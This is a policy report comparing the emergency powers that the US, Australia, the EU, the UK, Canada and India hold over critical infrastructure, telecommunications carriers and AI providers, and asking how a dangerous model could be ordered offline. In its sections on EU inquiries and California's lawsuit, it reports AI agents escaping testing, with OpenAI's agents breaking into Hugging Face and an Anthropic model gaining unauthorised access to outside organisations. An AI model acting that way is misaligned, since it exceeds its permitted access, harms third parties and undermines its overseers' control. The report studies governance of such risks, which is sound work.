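TSA has no comparable authority over an AI provider. If a pipeline company used a model to help control its pumps, TSA could require the company to isolate or disconnect that system. It could not make the provider withdraw the model from other customers, and hosting the model does not make a data centre a pipeline facility.

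### Australia's ladder

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers eleven sectors, including energy, health care, communications, and data storage or processing. In 2021, Parliament added emergency powers that let the government first demand information, then order a company to act, and finally intervene in its computer systems.

The home affairs minister must authorise each step. An incident must have happened, be happening or be imminent, and it must affect, or be likely to affect, a critical infrastructure asset. There must also be a material risk of serious prejudice to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security. The minister must also be satisfied that no existing regulatory system offers a practical and effective response. Parliament first wrote the powers for cyberattacks, and a 2024 amendment extended the directions to other serious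 incidents.

Suppose ransomware is spreading through a cloud company that stores hospital records. The Department of Home Affairs could first order the company to hand over information about what the attackers had reached. If the company was unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps to resolve the incident, the department could issue an action direction, for example to isolate a group of servers. It could do so only if the minister considered the direction necessary, proportionate and technically feasible.

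If an action direction would not work, the minister could ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, to intervene. The prime minister and the defence minister would both have to agree. The directorate's staff could then enter the premises, change how a computer works, disconnect it, or alter or delete data. The Act rules out offensive action against the attacker.

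Each authorisation lasts at most 20 days, though the minister can issue another. The minister must normally consult the company before authorising an action direction or an intervention, but can skip this if the delay would frustrate the response. A company that disobeys an action direction commits a criminal offence punishable by up to two years' imprisonment, a fine or both. The Act protects a company that complies in good faith from liability for doing so.

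Most review happens after the government has used the powers. The government must report each use to a parliamentary committee on intelligence and security. Companies cannot use the ordinary statute for challenging administrative decisions, but they can still ask the High Court or the Federal Court to find that the government exceeded its legal powers. A court may take longer to decide than the 20 days the authorisation lasts.

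The Act probably covers some AI infrastructure already. A commercial data centre or cloud host in Australia qualifies if it is mainly used to store or process data for governments, or business-critical data for operators of other critical infrastructure. An AI provider that runs models on its own Australian servers for such customers could also qualify, because inference is a form of data processing. But the Act's definition of a critical infrastructure asset excludes anything outside Australia. If a hospital in Melbourne uses a model running in Virginia, the government could order the hospital to disconnect from it, but would have a much weaker basis for giving orders to the provider.

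### The EU, the UK and Canada

The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 sets cybersecurity duties for medium-sized and large organisations in eighteen sectors. EU countries had to turn it into national law by October 2024, though most missed the deadline. It gives national authorities the strongest powers over "essential" entities, which include large cloud and data-centre companies. An authority can give an essential entity binding instructions, with a time limit, to prevent or remedy an incident, and can order it to stop breaking the rules.

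The authority must normally give reasons and let the company respond to its preliminary findings. It can act before hearing from the company if waiting would hinder an immediate response to an incident. The company can challenge the decision in the national courts. The maximum fine for an essential entity must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

If a company continues to disobey, the authority can temporarily suspend a certification or authorisation for its services, or ask a court or certification body to do so. It can also seek to have the chief executive temporarily barred from managerial duties. These measures might not take a model offline, since an AI provider may not need authorisation to offer one.

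NIS2 covers cloud computing but does not list AI models as a sector. It defines cloud computing as on-demand remote access to a flexible pool of shared computing resources, and its preamble includes software that customers use over the internet. A model served through an API fits that description fairly well. The provider could argue that it sells answers and gives customers no control over the computers that produce them. The data centre's operator could not argue this if it offers its services commercially and meets the size threshold. A model provider based outside the EU would have to appoint a representative in the EU if it counts as a cloud company.

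The UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 work similarly but cover less. They let regulators issue enforcement notices to cloud companies and operators of essential services, and fine them up to £17 million. They do not regulate data centres as a separate category. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 partly to close this gap, and the House of Commons gave it a second reading in January 2026. As introduced, it would cover data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use.

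The bill would also create a power much closer to an emergency order. The technology secretary could direct a regulated company to act when a threat to its network or information systems endangered national security, provided the direction was necessary and proportionate. The government would normally consult the company first and show Parliament the direction, with exceptions for national security. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to £17 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

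Regulators could also designate a supplier as critical if its failure could disrupt an essential service and cause significant harm to the economy or society. An AI provider that many hospitals depended on might meet that test even if it did not count as a cloud company.

Canada passed its law on the second attempt. The first bill, C-26, died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, and the government introduced a successor, Bill C-8, that June. Holland, who heads the authority that manages Canada's internet domain names, confirmed its passage in *Cybersecurity legislation has passed. Now the real work begins* (8 October 2026).

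Part of C-8 concerns telecommunications networks. The other part, as introduced, creates a Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act covering telecommunications, banking, clearing and settlement, nuclear energy, and federally regulated pipelines, power lines and transport. The cabinet names classes of operators in these fields and can order them to take any measure needed to protect a critical cyber system. An operator may not reveal that an order exists, except as needed to carry it out. Penalties reach C$15 million per violation, and each day a violation continues can count as a separate violation. The operator can challenge an order in the Federal Court, but the judge may rely on evidence the operator never sees.

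Although the law has passed, this part takes effect only when the cabinet sets a date, and the cabinet must also fill in the list of operators it covers. AI providers and independent data centres are not among the sectors in the bill as introduced, though the cabinet could add a service that it considered vital to national security or public safety. Until it does, an order could affect a model only through a customer, such as a bank, whose critical systems included the model.

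### Naming operators before an emergency

All these laws establish in advance, at least in part, who must obey. TSA notifies individual companies, and Canada's cabinet lists classes of companies. NIS2 relies mainly on sector and size, so a growing company can come under the law without being individually designated. Australia combines these approaches. Its Act defines categories of assets, and the minister can privately declare an additional asset critical if publicity would create a security risk.

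When a law lists the operators it covers, they have little room to dispute that it applies to them, but the list can miss a company that only recently became important. A definition can cover such companies without an update, but it leads to disputes like the one over whether an AI provider is a cloud company. A provider may not raise that argument until it receives an order, when delay would do the most harm. None of these laws has a separate list for providers of advanced models.

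A dangerous model also may not trigger the rules that cover its provider, because most of them protect a company's own systems against attack or disruption. Stealing a model's weights from the provider's servers is a recognisable cyber incident at the provider, but if the model works as intended and a customer uses it to attack a power grid, the incident is at the grid. Australia's law handles this best, because its test is based on harm to critical infrastructure and its directions can extend to related assets in the eleven sectors. The government would still have to show that the provider's Australian servers were such an asset and that an order to the grid operator would not be enough.

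| Regime | Trigger | Who must obey | Deadline | Penalty | Review | AI provider or data centre covered today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CISA emergency directives | Known or reasonably suspected substantial threat to an agency's information security | Federal civilian agencies; suppliers through them | Set each time; one day for SolarWinds, about two for Ivanti | No fine on agencies; suppliers can lose certification | Courts, but suppliers may lack standing | Only for services to federal civilian agencies |
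| US: TSA pipeline directives | Immediate need to protect transportation security | Notified pipeline and gas companies | Set in directive; 24 hours to report incidents | Up to $10,000 per violation before inflation | Oversight board; federal appeals court | No |
| Australia: 2018 Act | Incident affecting critical infrastructure, with risk of serious national harm | Companies linked to assets in eleven sectors | Set in direction; authorisation lasts up to 20 days | Up to two years' prison, a fine or both for defying an action direction | Parliamentary committee; limited court review | Many data centres; some providers with servers in Australia |
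| EU: NIS2 | Incident to prevent or remedy, or breach of security duties | Essential and important entities | Set by national authority | Maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for essential entities | National courts | Data centres generally; providers if they count as cloud companies |
| UK: 2018 regulations | Breach of security duties | Cloud companies and operators of essential services | Set in notice | Up to £17 million | Tribunal | Cloud hosts; providers arguably; the bill as introduced adds data centres |
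| Canada: C-8, as introduced | Need to protect a critical cyber system | Operators in classes that the cabinet lists | Set in order | Up to C$15 million per violation | Federal Court, with secret evidence | Not as such; possibly through a listed operator |

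## Emergency powers over telecommunications networks

Governments seized and closed telephone and radio networks long before they wrote cybersecurity laws. Their emergency powers let them order carriers, the companies that transmit calls and data for the public, to cut off service or to keep some services running when the network is damaged or overloaded. A government facing a dangerous AI model might need to do both, for example by cutting off an attacker's access while a hospital continues to use the model.

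### Section 706 of the Communications Act

The broadest American emergency power over telecommunications networks is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, titled "War powers of President" in the U.S. Code. The president's powers under it depend on the technology and the kind of emergency.

The power over radio stations has the lowest threshold. The president can use it after proclaiming that there is a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or some "other national emergency", or to preserve American neutrality. The president can then close a station, have its equipment removed, or let a government department run it.

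The president can use the emergency power over wire communication only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States, so a disaster is not enough. Congress added this power in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It expires no later than six months after the war or threat ends, and the two houses of Congress can set an earlier date. A separate power, available only during a war, lets the president give essential messages priority over other traffic. Carriers that comply are immune from liability for favouring those messages.

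If the government takes over a facility, it must pay the owner. An owner who thinks the amount the president sets is too low receives 75 per cent of it and can sue for more. The compensation clause covers only use or control by the government, so an owner whose station is closed but not taken over has no claim under it. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of at most $5,000, but a person who disobeys in order to harm the United States can go to prison for 20 years.

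JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) calls these powers sweeping and perhaps troubling. Section 706 does not define a threat of war, and the president alone decides whether one exists. A president determined to stop an AI model could in theory proclaim such a threat and close the cables serving a data centre, though this would be as indiscriminate as cutting the centre's power.

### Standard Operating Procedure 303

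Section 706 has no procedure for carriers to check that an urgent instruction is genuine. The US government created one only after a cutoff that went badly.

After bombers attacked London's transport system in July 2005, American authorities feared similar attacks in New York and cut mobile service in four road tunnels without warning the carriers or the public. NSTAC, a committee of industry executives that advised the president on telecommunications, describes the resulting disorder in government and business in *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*. Commuters and transit workers could not call 911, according to *Reply Brief*, a later court filing by Rotenberg, Butler and Tran.

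The committee recommended a simple process in which the government would speak "with one voice" and carriers would receive only authenticated decisions. On 9 March 2006, the federal body then responsible for emergency communications approved Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303). It applies to areas ranging from a tunnel to a whole metropolitan area.

A state's homeland security adviser, or an official at the Department of Homeland Security's operations centre, decides a cutoff is needed. The request goes to the National Coordinating Center, which authenticates it and asks the official a series of questions to check whether the cutoff is necessary. The centre also notifies the carriers in the area. A similar process restores service.

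SOP 303 may not compel carriers to shut down service. The legal research service midpage (2015) describes the shutdown process as voluntary. If so, a carrier could refuse even a well-authenticated request, and the government would need another power, such as section 706, to force it to comply.

SOP 303 also does not restrain officials who can switch off the equipment themselves. In August 2011, BART, the San Francisco area's rail operator, cut mobile service in four stations for three hours because of a planned protest over a police shooting. The Department of Homeland Security later said that BART had acted outside the procedure.

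### The EPIC ruling on secrecy

The BART cutoff led the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, to request the text of SOP 303 in July 2012. The department first said it could not find the document, then found it but withheld most of it. A district judge ordered its release in November 2013, according to EPIC's history of the case, but the federal appeals court in Washington overturned that decision in February 2015.

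The dispute concerned an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act for law-enforcement records whose release could endanger "any individual". DHS feared that bombers would learn how to get round a cutoff, and that impostors would copy the verification method, pose as officials, and have networks shut down or switched back on. EPIC argued that DHS had to identify the people at risk with some precision, but the court disagreed. The Department of Justice's *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015) summarises the ruling as finding that danger to anyone near an unexploded bomb was enough, and that DHS could withhold "much, if not all" of the document.

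The appeals court sent the case back for a decision on which parts could be published. The department released a fuller but still redacted version that July, and the Supreme Court declined to hear EPIC's appeal in January 2016.

The fear of impostors is a good reason to hide passwords and contact lists but a weaker reason to hide the criteria for cutting service, though someone who knew the screening questions could prepare answers. Rotenberg and colleagues, who represented EPIC, pointed out that secrecy also creates a safety risk. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American carriers, had warned that jamming devices can block 911 calls, and people may need those calls most in the emergencies SOP 303 is for.

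### India's suspension rules

India publishes its rules for shutdowns, and its Supreme Court has ruled that the government must also publish each order. The case arose from Jammu and Kashmir, where the government cut off communications in August 2019 as it ended the state's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, an editor at the Kashmir Times, challenged the restrictions, stating in her petition that internet and text-message services were still completely shut down after 115 days.

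The Supreme Court of India (2020) held that the constitution protects speech and business conducted over the internet. Before ordering a restriction on either, officials must have a legitimate goal and enough evidence to support the order, consider the alternatives, and choose the least restrictive measure. They must also limit the order's area and duration to what the emergency requires.

The government argued that it lacked the technology to allow access to some services and block others. The court replied that accepting this argument would give the government "a free pass" to impose a complete blackout every time. When the judges asked about blocking only social media, the government's lawyer said it could not be done, but the court found that officials should at least have tried to find out whether it could.

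The 2017 suspension rules, then in force, did not require the government to publish suspension orders. The court added that requirement, reasoning that people cannot challenge an order they have not seen. It also prohibited indefinite suspensions and told the official review committees to re-examine continuing ones at least every seven working days.

The judges told the government to review its orders, revoke any that broke the new requirements, and immediately consider restoring access to hospital services, government websites and limited online banking, but they did not order it to reconnect Kashmir. By May, the Supreme Court of India (2020) was hearing a new case over the authorities' decision to limit mobile internet in Kashmir to 2G. The petitioners wanted 4G, which is much faster.

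India's *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024*, issued by the Department of Telecommunications, replaced the 2017 rules and adopted some of the court's requirements. The home secretary, the top civil servant in the national or state home department, normally issues a suspension order. In unavoidable circumstances a less senior official can issue it, but it lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. The order must give reasons, define the area and type of service, and last no more than 15 days. The official must also have considered whether any other reasonable means would work.

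Each carrier appoints a "nodal officer" for every service area to receive and carry out suspension orders. A police officer of at least superintendent rank delivers each order in writing or through a secure electronic channel. A review committee meets within five days and can cancel the suspension.

The main weakness is that every committee member is a senior official of the government that issued the order. The rules also do not stop the government from issuing a new order when the 15 days run out.

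Officials do not always follow existing rules. On 20 July 2026, the government told carriers to suspend mobile internet in central Delhi during a protest march. Hindustan Times' *‘Govt ordered mobile internet shutdown till 6 pm around Jantar Mantar’* (2026) reports the Internet Freedom Foundation's complaint that the government had not published any order, although the Supreme Court had required publication six years earlier. Three days later, the government extended a suspension until 4.30pm and then, in another order, until midnight, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi sees its longest internet shutdown during students protest* (2026).

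### How often governments order shutdowns, and with what effect

Access Now (2026), a digital rights organisation, recorded at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most in any year, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had at least 95 of the 2025 shutdowns and India had 65 (Aryan, 2026, *India records 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, among top globally*). Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026) reports that India still ranked second in the world despite a decline, and describes further shutdowns in Delhi during a protest over the electoral roll. Nearly half of India's 935 recorded shutdowns since 2012 were in Jammu and Kashmir (Jadhav, 2026, *#DataViz*).

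These totals count a shutdown of a few hours in one district the same as one lasting months across a province, so they do not measure how much access people lost. But *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that shutdowns with no end date are also increasing each year. Governments have also used shutdowns for purposes unrelated to war or terrorism. Access Now's *#NoExamShutdown* (2026) describes governments across the Middle East and North Africa turning off the internet during student exams.

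Some of the harm falls on people unconnected to the threat. In Myanmar, shutdowns affected the emergency response to a major earthquake, according to CADE's *Asia Pacific accounts for majority of global internet shutdowns in 2025*. Other losses are harder to prove. Bhasin told the Indian Supreme Court that the Kashmir Times could not publish its Srinagar edition from 6 August to 11 October 2019. The court declined to rule that the restrictions had unlawfully deterred the press, because she had not shown that other newspapers suffered in the same way, and the government said some had kept publishing.

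There is much less evidence on whether shutdowns achieve their aims. The annual counts cannot settle this because they don't show what would have happened without the shutdowns. The authorities acted on a suspicion in the New York tunnels in 2005, so although no bomb went off, there may have been no attack to prevent. EPIC's own account suggests that the BART cutoff cut the protest short. In Delhi, repeated suspensions pushed protesters to look for other ways to communicate, and the government kept extending the suspensions. This suggests that a blackout may hinder people at first and become less effective as they adapt, but a handful of cases cannot establish a general pattern.

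Carriers can also cut off individual devices. FCC (2021) rules require them to disable contraband phones detected in prisons, once certain criteria are met. The rules also cover oversight, carriers' liability and 911 calls. Disabling individual phones doesn't affect people living near the prison, but somebody first has to identify the right devices.

### Keeping networks running

Carriers and broadcasters also have to help governments reach the public in an emergency. *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications*, a training page from FEMA, the US disaster agency, cites section 706 as the basis for rules on how radio, television and mobile companies deliver official warnings. American broadcasters install equipment that can interrupt programmes with a national alert, and they must test it weekly and monthly. Mobile carriers may choose to join the phone alert system, but those that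 join must follow the FCC's rules. In October 2018, the government sent a test message to phones across the country, and users could not opt out.

Testing has also shown that authentication does not stop authorised users from sending false alerts. During a drill in January 2018, a Hawaii state employee who was authorised to use the alert system sent the public a warning of an incoming missile. The state took 38 minutes to send a correction.

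Priority services determine whose calls get through when a network lacks capacity for everyone. With the American Wireless Priority Service, an approved official dials *272 before a number, and the network puts the call ahead of ordinary ones. A separate system covers the installation and repair of lines. Under the FCC's *Appendix A to Part 64*, organisations request a priority level for a particular service, and the government assigns and approves it. After a storm, the carrier already knows to repair an emergency call centre's line before a shop's.

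Police, fire and ambulance services can also use FirstNet, a dedicated network that AT&T operates with the federal FirstNet Authority. Their traffic can displace that of ordinary customers when the network is full. The Authority's *FirstNet Operations Manual* (2026) is meant to introduce public safety officials to the network's features for daily work and emergencies.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Federal Communications Commission began requiring most providers to report outages of 30 minutes or longer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters*. After Hurricane Katrina, the commission created a separate system for reporting damage during disasters.

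Carriers must now also coordinate with one another in severe disasters, which they had previously agreed to do voluntarily. According to the FCC, the main parts of that agreement included letting a damaged network's customers roam onto a competitor's network, helping each other, and keeping a database of contacts at carriers and emergency call centres. Carriers now have to test the roaming arrangements every year.

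The FCC (2024) requires providers to check each year that their contact details for emergency call centres are correct, after seeing cases in which a provider could not notify a centre about an outage.

### What carries over to AI providers

AI providers, like carriers, would need a way to authenticate orders, because an attacker could forge one. Someone who wanted to disrupt a hospital could impersonate an official and order a provider to shut down the model the hospital relies on. One remedy, modelled on India's nodal officers and the American coordinating centre, would be for each provider to name a person to receive orders and for a single government office to be available to confirm them at any hour. By contrast, Anthropic had to deal with several officials at once on 12 June 2026.

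Regular testing would also work for model shutdowns, but a full test would deprive customers of the model, whereas a test alert is only a brief annoyance. A provider could safely check its contacts and its process for authenticating orders every week, but it would have to test the shutdown itself on a small part of its service or on a copy of it.

Telecommunications law also shows the value of deciding before an emergency who needs protection. A carrier repairing lines after a storm can consult an existing list, whereas Commerce did not produce its list of organisations that could regain Mythos 5 until two weeks after the shutdown. AI providers would need a similar list of hospitals and emergency services, though even a priority user could not safely keep a model that was out of control.

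A telecommunications carrier usually needs a licence or other official authorisation, so the government knows who it is and can make emergency duties a condition of doing business. The United States has no general licence for AI providers.

A phone network also has a physical location. Officials can cut service in a tunnel because particular antennas cover it, whereas the same servers may run a model for users in Delhi and Dublin. A provider could block requests that appear to come from one city, but users can disguise their location, and a deployer's software may send requests from somewhere else. To suspend mobile internet in central Delhi, the government sent its order to companies such as Airtel, Reliance Jio and Vodafone Idea. An order to stop a model may also have to reach many more recipients, and for an open-weight model nobody could list them all.

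Shutting down one model should usually do less harm than an internet blackout. People can still call an ambulance without the model, and many can switch to another one, as Anthropic's customers could in June. This becomes less true as more essential services depend on the same model, and it would not be true if an order covered every comparable model at once.

An AI provider can often restrict service more selectively than a carrier can, so the Indian court's objection to blanket shutdowns applies with some force to AI. Officials should find out whether a narrower measure is feasible before issuing an order.

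## What existing law lets governments order an AI provider to do

Suppose security staff at several hospitals discover that criminals are breaking into their networks with a popular AI model, which finds weak points and writes code to exploit them. The model's provider is an American company that runs it on its own servers and on rented cloud servers. Officials show the company the evidence, but it declines to act.

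In December 2026, the European Commission could try to stop the company from offering the model in the EU, using an urgent procedure it adopted in July. Chinese regulators could suspend the service in China. The United States, where the company is based, has no statute written for this purpose, so its officials would have to adapt a law meant for something else, as they did with the export-control letter in June, or persuade a judge.

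### The EU's route from questions to withdrawal

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the large-scale dangers those models pose. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

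Enforcement of the EU's AI Act normally begins with a request for information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission require a provider to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to judge whether it is obeying the law. The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. *Article 92* requires it to first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows evaluators as much access as the provider's employees have, including to the weights and the hosting infrastructure. The European Commission can also make the provider turn off logging so that the company cannot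 see what the evaluators are testing.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also deals with what customers already have. The difference is small for a model that customers reach only through the provider's servers. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

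The Act does not clearly require the Commission to take these steps in order. It requires an evaluation before the Commission asks a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but for restriction, withdrawal or recall it requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore argue that it may go straight to withdrawal when the evidence is already strong.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request can also be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply, so the fine would come long after the weekend.

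Providers also have a right to be heard before the Commission requests a withdrawal. The Act gives them the protections of an older product safety law, in a clause that Prighter's *Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* reproduces. Under that law's *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), an authority must state its exact grounds and allow at least 10 working days for a response, unless the matter is too urgent. The EU's Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* sets out.

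### The Commission's urgent procedure

Under the July regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, made before a full investigation, that the evidence appears to show the provider has broken the Act.

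The hospital case fits this test fairly well. Attacks on hospitals endanger health, and a provider that has seen the evidence and done nothing is probably failing in its duty to reduce systemic risks. But if the model does not meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, the provider has mainly documentation and copyright duties, and the Commission would struggle to identify a breach.

A provider challenging such an order in court would have a good argument that the Commission had used a procedural regulation to give itself a new power. The Act authorises the Commission to write "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines, but its articles on model providers do not mention interim measures. The EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets include such measures in their main text. The Commission could answer that the Act already lets it seek a model's withdrawal, and that the regulation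 only sets out the procedure for doing so in an emergency.

Enforcement of interim measures is also uncertain. The Act lets the Commission fine providers for conduct such as ignoring an information request or a requested withdrawal, but it does not list disobeying an interim measure. The Commission might have to base the fine on the underlying breach instead.

The European Commission can have a model taken off the EU market, but even if the provider complied fully, a criminal outside the EU could keep using it to attack a hospital in Lyon. To prevent this, the provider would have to cut off the attackers wherever they were, and the EU AI Act gives the Commission no clear power to demand a worldwide shutdown.

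Data-protection authorities have an older power to order companies to stop processing personal data. Italy's authority used it against OpenAI on 30 March 2023, with immediate effect for Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. A European regulator can thus get a service taken offline quickly if the company cooperates. But the Italian authority suspected OpenAI itself of breaking privacy law, whereas in the hospital case the attackers are stealing patients' records.

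### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers to seek information about the summer's escapes from testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal information requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

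Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open in December or January. A spokesperson for the Commission would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

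A provider could not use the research exemption for a model that the public was already using. The pace of these inquiries is also a weak guide to how fast the Commission would act in an emergency, since it was examining past incidents and had less reason to hurry. But the inquiries do show how slow the ordinary route can be, because the Commission was still on the first step more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

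### Emergency economic powers

American presidents base most sanctions on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. To use it, the president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The government can then block or forbid dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. An order can take effect the day the president signs it, and deliberate violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

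If a Russian gang were attacking the hospitals, the government could sanction it that same Saturday, making it illegal for the provider to serve the gang's members. But the provider might not know which accounts were theirs, and the model would stay online for everyone else, including any unidentified attackers.

Shutting down the whole model would be much harder to justify, because no foreign property is obviously involved when an American company serves American customers. Government lawyers might argue that the provider's foreign investors bring it under the Act, which covers "any interest" a foreigner has. A court might well reject that argument because it stretches a sanctions law so far.

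Presidents also may not use the Act to restrict the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. Congress added this exemption in 1988 and broadened it in 1994. In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok, partly because the videos that users shared were informational materials.

An AI provider would argue that the exemption also covers its model's answers, which are mostly text, code and images. The government could reasonably reply that it does not, because a model generates each answer on demand and the Treasury's sanctions rules have long excluded material that does not yet exist at the time of the transaction. The exemption also leaves out some material that export law controls to prevent terrorism or the spread of weapons, which might include working attack code. A judge would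 have to decide between these arguments with very little precedent on chatbots.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 mainly lets the US government make companies produce things. The government can require a company to fulfil a defence contract before its other orders and can direct how companies distribute materials, services and facilities. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to obtain Anthropic's models without the company's limits on military use, which is close to the opposite of a shutdown.

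On the Saturday of the attacks, officials could use the Act to help the hospitals. They could order a cybersecurity company to take hospital work first, or have another AI provider reserve computing capacity for the defenders. They could also demand information, as the Biden administration did in 2023 when it relied on the Act to require developers of very large models to report their safety test results.

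The Act gives officials less clear authority to shut a model down. The Commerce Department's rules for allocating scarce goods allow it to direct a company to stop or reduce production, or to stop using certain facilities. Read literally, these rules would let an official direct the provider to stop using its chips to run the model. But allocations are meant to move resources to where the country's defence needs them, and a shortage of chips is not the problem here. Deliberate disobedience carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, so the threat of prosecuting executives would matter more than the fine. The Act's main powers also lapse unless Congress renews them.

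### Rules on foreign suppliers

The US government has clearer authority over providers from countries it treats as adversaries, such as China or Russia. A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology supplied by companies under such a country's control or jurisdiction if the transactions pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

Commerce issued its first company-wide ban under these rules in June 2024, against the Russian security firm Kaspersky. Kaspersky had to stop new sales within a month and stop sending updates to American customers about two months after that. Commerce did not require people to delete software they already had.

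A similar ban could stop American businesses from buying access to a Chinese provider's model, and stop American cloud companies from selling it on the provider's behalf. The provider would normally have 30 days to respond to a preliminary decision, which is too slow for a weekend emergency. The rules also rest on the 1977 Act, so the exemption for information could limit this ban too. They do not cover the American provider in the hospital case.

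Two powers described earlier in this report would work little better. Another letter like the one in June could cut off foreign users, but some criminals are American and others can pose as Americans. Section 706 of the Communications Act would require the president to proclaim at least a threat of war before closing the communication lines to a data centre.

Criminal law mostly targets the attackers. The executive order of June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. A provider that knowingly kept serving identified criminals might also be charged with helping them, but an indictment does not by itself require the provider to take the model offline.

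### Court injunctions and California's suit against OpenAI

A judge can order a company to stop doing something if the government has a legal claim against the company. In an emergency, a government lawyer can ask for a temporary restraining order, which a duty judge may grant at the weekend. A federal court can grant one before hearing from the company if waiting would cause irreparable harm. That order lasts up to 14 days, and can be extended once, while the court prepares to hear both sides. A federal injunction can also bind others who knowingly help the company disobey it, which might include a cloud host that keeps running the model.

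To get a court order against an AI provider, a government needs a suitable legal claim, which is difficult to find. California is trying public nuisance, a long-established legal term for conduct that endangers or interferes with the community at large. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety, and argues that this makes the company a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

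California alleges that OpenAI's poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

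California could bring a similar claim over the hospitals, and if the provider was based in San Francisco, an order from a local court could affect users everywhere. The claim would be weaker in that the hospital attackers are customers, whom the provider would blame, whereas OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. But that defence would be much less persuasive because the provider refused to act after seeing the evidence. The provider would probably also argue that a shutdown restricts speech protected by the First Amendment, and a judge might prefer a narrower order blocking the attackers' accounts and the kind of help they were getting.

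An injunction is still probably the best American option for stopping an American provider within days. It does not depend on a foreign threat, it can cover every user, and a company that defies it is in contempt of court. But getting one is uncertain, because the judge may know little about AI and would have to decide quickly whether the evidence was good enough. Governments may also be slow to file, as California was when it took almost four months to sue after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

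### The voluntary framework for new models

The federal government has more influence before a model is released. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help the government choose those partners.

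Industry had resisted even this. Lawfare reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. The draft gave the government 90 days. One worry was that a voluntary review could become a licensing system.

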